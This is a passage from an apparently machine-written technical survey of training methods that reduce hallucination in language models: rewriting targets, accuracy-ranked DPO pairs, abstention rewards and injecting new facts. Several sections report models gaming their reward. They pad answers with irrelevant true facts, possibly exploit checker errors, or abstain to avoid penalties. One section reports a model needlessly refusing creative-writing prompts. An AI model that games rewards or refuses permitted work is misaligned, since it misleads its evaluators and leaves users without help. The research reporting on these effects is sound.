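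Recall Rewrite's largest loss was 3.2 points on the instruction test, all of it due to refusals. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing, and did as well as ordinary SFT on the prompts it answered. The training data contained a refusal to tell a joke, and FLAME's sorting step would have left that kind of prompt alone.

In mathematics, Recall Rewrite lost 2.3 points without refusing anything. It failed 102 problems that ordinary SFT solved and solved 71 that ordinary SFT failed. Becker and colleagues attribute the loss to chance differences between training runs. That is plausible because the errors were ordinary slips, such as a missed step, but confirming it would take repeated runs.

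Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in calls to GPT-5 mini for the whole dataset. That is about 1.3 cents per prompt, or about $12,700 for a million similar prompts. The base model must also generate ten answers for every claim that needs stored knowledge, which came to almost 400,000 answers in this experiment. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 mini cost was for splitting answers into claims and writing questions. These steps don't depend on the base model, so a developer could reuse their results for the next model and pay only for judging its answers and rewriting the targets.

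FLAME requires much less work, since it needs only a sorted list of prompts and samples from the base model. UNIT falls in between because it uses the model's probabilities instead of asking it questions. *PRISM* (2026) describes two methods that avoid rewriting altogether. NOVA filters training data by how familiar the model is with it, and a form of distillation replaces the single correct next token with probabilities spread across possible tokens. This distillation resembles the self-distillation that protected old facts in the interference experiments. The 2026 comparison included neither method, so their tradeoff between coverage and accuracy on the same prompts is unknown.

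## Ranking the model's own answers by accuracy

Rewriting supervised answers requires deciding which claims are already part of the model's knowledge. Preference training can avoid this decision by using retrieval to judge the model's own answers rather than write new ones. In the *FLAME* pilot, only preference training of this kind improved on the base model.

### An example with four answers

Suppose a model writes four biographies of Ada Morland, the invented botanist. An automatic checker scores each one's accuracy as FActScore does, by the share of its claims that retrieved passages support. In Lin and colleagues' version, the SFT model also grades each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, without looking anything up. The helpfulness score is the average of three such grades.

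| Answer | Claims | Supported | Accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 80% | 3.67 |
| B | 15 | 9 | 60% | 3.33 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 50% | 3.67 |
| D | 30 | 9 | 30% | 4.00 |

A is the most accurate answer and D the least, so A is chosen and D is rejected. Lin and colleagues discard the pair if the two helpfulness scores differ by more than 0.5, which makes the model less likely to learn that a terse or evasive answer is better than a useful one. A and D differ by 0.33 in helpfulness, so the pair stays. If A's helpfulness score had been 3.33, the difference would have been 0.67 and the prompt would have produced no accuracy pair, even though C and D are close enough in helpfulness to form one.

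The same four answers also yield a helpfulness pair, in which D is chosen and B is rejected. Training on both pairs would lower D's probability because it is inaccurate, with 21 false claims, and raise it because it is helpful.

DPO treats each answer as a whole, so training on the accuracy pair also rewards A's two false claims and penalises D's nine correct ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by labelling each sentence as correct or false, then training only on the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the false sentences of the rejected one.

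### The first results

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, tested accuracy-ranked pairs on biographies and medical questions. They had Meta's early Llama-1 7B model write ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. They formed pairs the same way as the later *FLAME* pilot and ran SFT on all the answers before DPO.

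They ranked the answers in two ways. One used FActScore, and the other needed no outside source. For the second, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1 answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group that agreed with each other. If 18 of the 20 answers gave the same birth year, the score was 0.9. As described, the score doesn't depend on whether the claim gives that year, so a claim with a different year would also get 0.9.

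The table shows average claims per answer for 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data.

| Model | Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical: correct | Medical: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | SFT | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama-1 7B | DPO, ranked by FActScore | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama-1 7B | DPO, ranked by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
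| Llama-2 7B | SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | DPO, ranked by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Ranking by FActScore cut false claims in every case without reducing correct ones. Ranking by confidence also reduced false claims in biographies, but it reduced correct ones too, and it didn't help Llama-1 with medical questions.

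Llama-1 wrote the answers used to train both Llama-1 and Llama-2, so only the Llama-1 rows show the effect of training a model on its own answers. The Llama-2 results show that accuracy ranking can work with another model's answers when the same model writes both answers in each pair. The later result in which Qwen2 gained from Baichuan1's pairs also supports this.

Since FActScore both ranked the training answers and measured the results, the models could have learnt to exploit its mistakes. Tian and colleagues had people check a sample of Llama-1's answers against Wikipedia. These checkers found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% for biographies, almost the same gain as FActScore measured, and from 66% to 84% for medical answers, where FActScore measured a gain of 27 points. GPT-4 also judged the trained Llama-1 less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 questions.

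### How helpfulness training adds false claims

Lin and colleagues added accuracy pairs to general training on Llama-2 70B. Unlike a model trained only to write biographies, theirs also had to tell stories and give advice. They generated 20,000 new prompts with Meta's chat model and had their SFT model write four answers to each. Ranking the answers by helpfulness gave 18,454 pairs. Ranking them by accuracy, only for prompts that call for facts, gave 3,315. When they trained on both, they drew equally from the two sets, so each accuracy pair came up much more often than each helpfulness pair.

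The win rate in the table is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons won against ordinary DPO (DPO on helpfulness pairs after SFT on human answers). The other columns are for the 183 biographies from the pilot.

| SFT answers | DPO pairs | Win rate | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Human | Helpfulness | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
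| Human | Accuracy | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME | None | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME | Helpfulness | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| FLAME | Both | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Ordinary DPO made the model much more helpful but added 11.7 claims per biography, of which 8.2 were false. The SFT model had written both answers in every pair, so DPO introduced no outside facts that could explain the increase. The grading is a more likely cause. The judge was told to reward relevant and complete answers but had no documents to check them against, and such judges tend to prefer longer answers. After ordinary DPO, answers were 64% longer on AlpacaEval and 22% longer for biographies. A model that learns to give more detail about everyone will run out of facts sooner for obscure people. For example, the model trained with ordinary DPO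 wrote a detailed biography of the little-known Marianne McAndrew that contained many errors, while the model trained with the full method wrote a fairly short one.

Training on accuracy pairs alone reversed the effect on false claims, but the 40.8% win rate shows the answers were less helpful than those from ordinary DPO. They were still considerably more helpful than the answers the SFT model gave before DPO.

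The full method, in the last row, beat ordinary DPO by 5.6 points on FActScore with no loss of helpfulness. Much of that gain came from changing the SFT answers. After SFT on the FLAME answers, DPO with helpfulness pairs alone scored 46.3, and adding the accuracy pairs raised the score by only 1.6 points. The accuracy pairs helped more on the factual prompts in AlpacaEval, where they raised the score from 43.9 to 48.7. The full method still made nine more false claims per biography than the FLAME model did before DPO, so the accuracy pairs offset only part of the harm from helpfulness training.

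Lin and colleagues also tried to get more accuracy pairs from the same answers, starting from the model trained on human-written ones. Using every pair with an accuracy gap of at least 0.2 increased the number from 3,315 to 5,126, but FActScore only rose from 44.9 to 45.0. Dropping the restriction to factual prompts raised FActScore to 46.8 but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Accuracy is a poor way to choose between answers to creative prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon.

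### Length matching and online training

Accurate answers are often short, so a model trained with DPO can learn to write less. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to prevent this by pairing answers of similar length. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taught it to reason before answering, and sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts. From each set of ten, they took the pair with the largest gap in accuracy, provided the gap was more than 10 percentage points and the lengths differed by no more than 10%.

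They compared this with online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers as it changes. For each prompt, it writes four answers, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the others. The reward for an answer is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number that web search results support. The last term adds a bonus of $\mu$ if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model. The $+1$ in the first term avoids division by zero but also slightly rewards detail. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.50 on this term, one with ten scores 0.91, and one with fifty scores 0.98.

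The table gives averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT on the most accurate own answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on length-matched pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
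| Online, accuracy and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, accuracy and judge ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

With length matching, DPO gave more correct claims than before, but the judge preferred the original model's answers in most comparisons. The best online version won 54.4% of comparisons, 16.6 points more than DPO. However, its reward included the judge's preference, while the DPO pairs were ranked by accuracy alone. Without that preference in the reward, online training won 43.5%, only about a third of the original lead over DPO. DPO and online training improved accuracy by similar amounts.

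The accuracy-and-detail row has the best accuracy and the most correct claims but the lowest win rate, so counting correct claims isn't enough. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

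### Rewards that teach a model to abstain

A model can also avoid a false claim by answering "I don't know", but a reward for correct answers alone doesn't encourage this. *KARL* (2026) reports an experiment in which correct answers to short questions earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0. Accuracy improved, but the model stopped abstaining altogether. A guess about Ada Morland's birth year with a 3% chance of being right earns 0.03 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

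*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) defines success differently, using a binary retrieval-augmented reward that is 0 if any part of an answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. An admission of ignorance contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward as a correct answer. The model could therefore get full reward by always abstaining, but a penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this.

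The ideal model under the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results. Correct answers and admissions of ignorance both have a reward of 1, so their ratio stays the same. Wrong answers become negligible when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the original model gives the right birth year 3% of the time, gives a wrong one 92% of the time, and says it doesn't know the other 5%. With a small $\beta$, the ideal model would give the right year 37.5% of the time and abstain the other 62.5%. On a familiar question, with 90% correct answers, 9% wrong and 1% abstentions, it would be right almost 99% of the time. This ideal applies only to the training prompts, where wrong answers can be identified by their reward. On a new question, the model has to rely on any signals it has of its own uncertainty.

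On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B trained with these signals abstained on 55.2% of questions when told it could say "I don't know". Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a best guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

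The biographies changed in a similar way. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Such a strict reward would be expected to shorten answers, since an answer with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, has only a 36% chance of containing no error. Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on length-matched pairs. This reduced the average share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 53.4%, while the binary reward reduced it to 37.5%. They point out that the chosen answers in a fixed dataset still contain errors even after the model has improved.

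General ability hardly changed. The AlpacaEval score went from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas an online reward based on the share of supported claims lowered it to 42.2. The researchers stopped training if a score on any general test fell by more than 10%, so those tests also influenced which version they kept. The penalty coefficient also needs to be chosen carefully, since in one comparison 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers and 0.003 prevented this.

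Later work examines how abstention can replace answering during training. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, three wrong and one "I don't know". Many online methods subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. With only two different rewards in the group, the abstention's normalised score is always $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, however slightly its reward exceeds that of a wrong answer. *KARL* points out more generally that giving abstention any higher reward than a wrong answer favours abstention in such groups. If the model then abstains in all four answers, the rewards are equal and the question provides no further reward signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the penalty for moving away from the reference model can fail in this situation too. *KARL* uses two stages, so that the model first explores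 what it can answer and only then learns when to abstain.

How often a model should abstain depends on how harmful a mistake is. *TIAR* (2026) describes an earlier scheme in which the user sets a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns a reward of $2t - 1$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 1$ on average, so the model should abstain whenever $p$ is below $t$. TIAR drops the user's setting and adapts to the difficulty of the question instead.

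Preference pairs can also teach abstention, with "I don't know" as the chosen answer and a wrong answer as the rejected one. When the model generates both answers, this works only if it already abstains sometimes. Otherwise, the developer has to write some abstentions or first teach the model to abstain through SFT.

### Repairing existing preference pairs

Many developers already have large sets of preference pairs, but in some pairs the chosen answer is the false one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents F-DPO, a method for using these sets. GPT-4o-mini labels every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one isn't, F-DPO swaps them. To create more rejected answers, the researchers also had a language model insert two or three errors into correct answers.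 The final set had 45,000 pairs, 20,000 of which contrasted a factual answer with a hallucinated one.

For those 20,000 pairs, F-DPO changes the loss to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(m - \lambda)\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO margin and $\lambda$ was 100 in the main experiment. With $\beta = 0.1$, each of these pairs would start with a weight of almost 1 instead of 0.5 and keep at least half its weight until the margin reached 100. Ordinary DPO would long since have moved on. This makes the factual pairs count for much more, but it also keeps pushing down answers that are already very improbable, which is the condition for the squeezing effect.

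On held-out prompts from the same collection, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 0.424 to 0.084. Ordinary DPO on the unrepaired pairs lowered it only to 0.302. Swapping the labels alone gave 0.280 and changing the loss alone gave 0.150, so the loss contributed more than the corrected labels.

These figures are hard to compare with the others in this section, because the rate is the share of whole answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, and some of its scores reflect something other than accuracy. It gave one answer 1 out of 10 for going along with a request to break into encrypted communications, and gave 9 to the answer that declined. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests. On AlpacaEval, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.017 to 0.030, or from about 14 answers to 24, and most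 of the other six models changed little. Better independent evidence comes from Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

F-DPO doesn't test training on the model's own answers, since its pairs came from a public dataset and a rewriting model. Only rejected answers were rewritten, so the model could learn to recognise traces of the rewriter instead of the errors.

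### How safe the model's own answers are

Training a model on its own answers removes the risk of teaching it to state facts it could only have got from someone else. However, ranking those answers can't teach the model a fact it never produces, and may miss one it rarely produces. If the model gives Morland's correct birth year in 5% of its answers, the chance that at least one sample contains it is 19% with four samples and 40% with ten. Accuracy-ranked training can still help the model use what it has stored. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, Llama-2 went from 12.2 to 17.1 correct claims about people outside the training set, and it can only have drawn the extra facts from its existing knowledge.

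Errors that appear in every answer are a more serious problem. Qwen3-4B-Base consistently gave 27% as dark matter's share of all matter. If all four sampled answers include that figure, the error won't affect which answer ranks first, even if the checker marks it false each time. A binary reward would give all four answers 0, and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Ranking by confidence would favour the mistake, because the model repeats it reliably. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models memorise false claims from rewarded attempts, which is another reason not to leave such errors in chosen answers.

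Sentence-level training solves part of this problem. *Mask-DPO* masks the false sentence in the chosen answer so that it has no effect, and makes the same sentence less likely when it appears in the rejected answer. The model still doesn't learn the right figure, so it may state another wrong number instead of leaving the figure out.

The checker's mistakes also affect what the model learns. Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors their checker found, and this ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with a human ranking. If there are no ties, the two rankings agree on which of two answers has more errors about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Random mistakes mostly weaken the training signal, but consistent ones can train the model to do the wrong thing. For example, a checker limited to Wikipedia may teach the model to leave out true details that Wikipedia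 lacks.

Testing with a different checker helps detect this, although two checkers may share the same faults. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and testing, but both followed the same procedure, and nobody checked the results by hand. Tian and colleagues collected human ratings, which are stronger evidence that the gains are real, at least for short biographies and medical answers.

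An accuracy score can also reward a model for saying less. The helpfulness limit, length matching and the judge's preference are all meant to prevent this. When Tian and colleagues ranked Llama-1's biographies by confidence, accuracy rose from 57% to 78%, which makes it easy to miss that each biography contained about three fewer correct facts on average.

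## Teaching new facts on purpose

Ranking a model's own answers can't teach it a fact that none of them contains. A developer who wants a model to know last month's news or the contents of a company's manuals therefore has to train it on unfamiliar facts, a practice researchers call knowledge injection. Researchers usually test whether the model then answers correctly about the subjects of the training documents. The *FLAME* pilot instead tested models on people outside the training set. A model that learnt Ada Morland's birth year but also learnt to invent birth years for everyone else could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

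### Storing a fact and producing it when asked

A model can store a fact and still answer wrongly. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore split accuracy into two factors:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \Pr[\text{stored}] \times \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{stored}]$$

If a model has stored 80% of the facts in some documents and produces 70% of those when asked, it answers 56% of the questions correctly. If it produced 75% of them instead, it would answer 60% correctly without having stored anything new.

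Yamamoto and Kawahara use continued pretraining to store facts and preference training to make them easier to produce. This distinction is useful but hard to measure, because researchers usually have to infer from a model's answers whether it has stored a fact. The formula also leaves out lucky guesses, which matter on multiple-choice tests.

### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested continued pretraining on Wikipedia passages about US events from August to November 2023, which were too recent for the models to have seen. GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages, and the researchers kept 910 after checking them by hand. They trained three models on the original passages, then repeated the training with ten paraphrases of each passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

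| Model | No training | Original passages | With paraphrases | Retrieval, no training | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| Orca-2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 |

Paraphrases helped all three models, but retrieval helped them much more. Training also made the models slightly worse at using retrieved passages. Results were similar for subjects that pretraining had probably covered. On one anatomy test, training raised Mistral's accuracy from 55.6% to 57.0%, while retrieval raised it to 68.1%. On this evidence, a developer who can supply the documents with each question has little reason to train the model on them.

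### EntiGraph: many accounts of the same documents

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, made training much more effective by generating a far larger and more varied text from the same documents. In their method, EntiGraph, a language model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then describes how each pair or group of three is related while referring to the document. Twenty of these entities form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short text can yield many different descriptions.

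The documents were 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Yang and colleagues used EntiGraph with GPT-4 to expand the documents' 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, then trained Llama 3 8B on the result, along with some general text to limit forgetting. The model's accuracy on 4,609 four-choice questions, answered without access to the documents, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents instead lowered its accuracy. Simple paraphrases improved accuracy more slowly than EntiGraph did, and the researchers stopped generating them at 38 million tokens.

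It may seem odd that rewriting helps, since it adds no facts. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which training memorises stated links but infers none. Suppose one chapter says that Ada Morland taught at a certain college and another says that the college closed in 1970. The model learns both links, but not the one between Morland and the closure. EntiGraph writes that link down. In the simplified model, accuracy after $t$ synthetic texts is roughly

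$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

where $p$ is the share of links stated in the source, $C$ is the most that further links can add, and $\mu(k)$ is the share of those links that the model picks up at rate $a_k$. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then flattens, because the remaining links are harder to reach and links that don't follow from the documents never appear. A curve of this form fitted the measured results closely.

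Llama without EntiGraph training reached 60.4% with retrieval, so EntiGraph training gave 80% as much improvement as retrieval did. Combining EntiGraph training with retrieval reached 62.6%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the 80% figure, but it may be too favourable. When Yamamoto and Kawahara repeated the training and counted every question, including those without a usable answer, accuracy was only about 47%. They also had to replace the general text because part of it is no longer available, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference.

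Yang and colleagues also tested the trained models for false claims by asking them to summarize articles given only the title and author. GPT-4 checked each claim against the article. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original documents mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added important true claims and only slightly more false ones. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only articles in the training data.

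### Preferring the new fact to the current answer

Preference training can target a wrong or outdated answer by using the new fact as the chosen answer and the model's current answer as the rejected one. Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024) use this to change single facts in *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*. In their method, KDPO, they sample the model's current answer, train for eight steps and sample again, stopping when the model gives the new answer or after ten rounds.

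KDPO also changes how the model writes the rejected answer. Suppose a test edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's birthplace from the model's answer, "Rosario, Argentina", to "Milan, Italy". Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which may damage the model's knowledge of Rosario. KDPO instead shows the model the new answer one word at a time and records the word it predicts next. After "Milan", the model already predicts "Italy", so both answers contain that word, its gradients cancel, and training changes only the city.

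After 100 edits to Llama-3-8B with KDPO, the model gave the new answer 90.2% of the time, averaged over four datasets, compared with 87.7% for the best version of ordinary fine-tuning. KDPO was much better at leaving unrelated knowledge unchanged, scoring 41.7 compared with 12.5 or less for fine-tuning, though still far from 100. On questions that require reasoning from the new fact, KDPO scored only 40.9, so the model often couldn't use a fact that it could state.

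Changing the rejected answers made little difference at first: after 100 edits, ordinary DPO did about as well as KDPO. After 500 edits, Llama-2 7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 41.2% to 38.8% with KDPO and to 35.7% with DPO.

*PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) uses the same kind of pair to teach a model whole articles. The study took 128 Japanese entertainment news articles from May to July 2024, after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's training data ended. In each round, another language model wrote 200 paraphrases and 50 question-and-answer pairs for every article. The target model was trained on the paraphrases, then on the questions and answers with SFT. Finally, it answered the questions, and DPO trained it to prefer the correct answers to its own.

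Accuracy on new questions about the articles rose from 2% to 54% after one round and peaked at 68%. With ten times as many questions, it reached 82% in the second round. The table shows the best result on new questions when one stage is missing.

| Training | Best accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| All three stages | 68% |
| Without continued pretraining | 32% |
| Without SFT | 30% |
| Without DPO | 46% |
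| SFT only | 26% |

Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so the standard error is 4 to 5 points, and taking the best of several rounds makes every row look somewhat better. The gaps between the full method and the others are still too large to be noise. The model also lost some general ability, though Yamamoto and Kawahara describe the loss as minimal. Its score on a Japanese conversation test fell from 4.42 to 3.81 over seven rounds.

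Some of the gain from DPO may have come from leaving out unnecessary details rather than from better memory. In one example, the model had to name the three Fujii Kaze songs that topped a chart in Thailand. After SFT, it named all three correctly but added an invented claim that one had been at number one for six weeks. After DPO, it named only the three songs. Leaving out such details is useful, but the judge marked an answer wrong if it contained any error, so the model may have known more before DPO than its score suggested.

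### When the rejected answer is already right

Using the model's own answer as the rejected one makes sense when that answer is wrong, but after successful continued pretraining it is often correct. In a later study, Yamamoto and Kawahara applied the same kind of DPO to a model trained on EntiGraph-style text from QuALITY and found that about two thirds of the rejected answers were already correct. They differed from the chosen answers mainly in style, and were longer in at least 98% of pairs. DPO was therefore lowering the probability of facts that the model had just learnt.

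Their remedy, style-debiased DPO, has a judge model check the rejected answer in each pair. If it is false, training proceeds as usual. If it is true, the labels are the wrong way round for learning facts, so the method reverses them and gives the pair a weight of $w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\beta m) & \text{if the rejected answer is false} \\ -w\log\sigma(-\beta m) & \text{if the rejected answer is true} \end{cases} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

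Here $m$ is the usual DPO margin and $p$ is the share of pairs with a false rejected answer.

Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate the weight with five pairs, two with a false rejected answer and three with a true one. Suppose every pair pushes the model one unit towards the style of the chosen answers, and the two with a false rejected answer also each push it one unit towards the right facts. Ordinary DPO then gives five units of style and two of fact. With $p = 2/5$, the weight is $(2/5)/(3/5) = 2/3$. Subtracting the other three pairs at this weight cancels the style effects, since $2 \times 1 - 3 \times 2/3 = 0$, and leaves the two units of fact.

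Discarding the three pairs would leave two units of style. Labelling them at random, as tie training does, would weaken the effect of style but wouldn't cancel it. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if style differs in the same way in both groups of pairs, so Yamamoto and Kawahara limit how far training moves the model. They also penalize the model if a correct rejected answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. Reversing the labels also made the model less likely to end its answers. In early runs, it repeated a sentence until it reached the length limit, so Yamamoto and Kawahara excluded the end-of-answer token from the loss.

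The method depends heavily on how the judge is set up. When GPT-5 mini was given only the two answers, it judged about 11% of the rejected ones false. When it was also given the source article, and answers that used little of the article's wording got a lower score, the figure was about 33%. Yamamoto and Kawahara used this stricter test for QuALITY.

### Results of style-debiased DPO

For the QuALITY test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on 449 million tokens of synthetic text and then on up to 52,582 preference pairs. The table shows accuracy when the model answers without access to the articles. For each preference-training run, it gives the result from the best checkpoint.

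| Preference training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.21% |
| DPO, original settings | 52.77% |
| DPO, best setting on all pairs | 56.53% |
| DPO, best setting after removing pairs with true rejected answers | 56.79% |
| SamPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length | 57.32% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17% |

Lowering the learning rate stopped DPO from doing harm, but neither that nor removing the misleading pairs clearly improved accuracy. Correcting for length helped a little, and style-debiased DPO did best. Yamamoto and Kawahara estimate that matching its accuracy through continued pretraining alone would have taken another 409 million tokens, nearly 40 times as many as the preference data contains. They base this estimate on a single point on EntiGraph's published curve.

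The gain on QuALITY is less secure than it looks in the table, because it depends on stopping training at the right time. Over three training runs, the best checkpoints averaged 58.55%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, and all three beat the starting model. But at the end of training, the average was 56.83%, only 0.6 points above the starting model, and one run scored below it.

The results on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, are much clearer. One example question is which club the footballer Brian Kidd played for in a given period. The answer is Manchester United for 1967–1974 and Arsenal for 1974–1976. Yamamoto and Kawahara taught three models the old and new facts for 8,819 such cases, then applied each kind of preference training. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

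| Model | False rejected answers | Continued pretraining only | With DPO | With style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.8% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

DPO seriously damaged the two models whose rejected answers were mostly true, but barely damaged Gemma, whose rejected answers were mostly false. This supports the explanation that DPO was suppressing correct knowledge. However, DPO didn't improve Gemma either, so mostly false rejected answers aren't enough to make DPO work.

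Since DPO and style-debiased DPO used the same questions and correct answers, Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the gain came from better access to stored facts. That is plausible, but preference training could also have stored some facts, and they didn't test storage separately. One result for Qwen looks more like interference between facts. On questions about the new fact with an explicit date, accuracy fell from 0.901 to 0.870, and 71.8% of the newly wrong answers were answers to a different case.

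The AToKE results come from one training run per model. GPT-5 mini judged both the training pairs and the final answers, and nobody checked its judgments by hand. About 3.5% of the test questions also appeared word for word in training, though removing them changed accuracy by no more than 0.001. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

The more serious limit for hallucination is that neither test counts all the false claims in an answer, so a model could score higher while making more of them. On QuALITY, style-debiased DPO lengthened the average answer from 28 words to 200. When the model chose the wrong option, it typically told a coherent but false version of the story, as confidently as when it was right. On AToKE, Llama's average answer grew from 6 words to 272, largely because some answers repeated the same sentences over and over.

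Teaching new facts may also harm performance on other tasks. In the QuALITY experiment, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 52.5% to 44.4% after continued pretraining and to 41.8% after style-debiased DPO. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.6% to 53.1% and then to 51.1%. Most of the loss came from the continued pretraining used to store the facts, before preference training began.

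### Learning from a copy that can see the document

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the new information to correct the model's answers while it writes them. Their method uses two copies of one model. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a demonstration, such as a correct answer. The student writes an answer, and at every token training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's:

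$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $c$ is the extra text that only the teacher sees. Shenfeld and colleagues derived this version of the loss but found that reversing the order of the two distributions worked best in practice. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training. The student has to learn the extra information in $c$, whereas distillation from a frozen snapshot, which protects old facts, gives the snapshot no extra information.

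Suppose the student writes that Ada Morland was a botanist born in 1928. A teacher with her biography in its context also gives "botanist" a high probability, so training changes little at that word. For the year, the teacher gives most of the probability to 1931, so the student receives a strong correction. SFT on a finished biography would instead train the student on someone else's wording throughout.

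To test this on new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 and generated questions and answers from them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it in three ways. Strict scoring required every detail to be right, while lenient scoring required some correct information and nothing false. The third test used indirect questions that required the new facts without naming them, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

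| Method | Strictly correct | Leniently correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Retrieval that always finds the right article | 91% | 100% | 100% |

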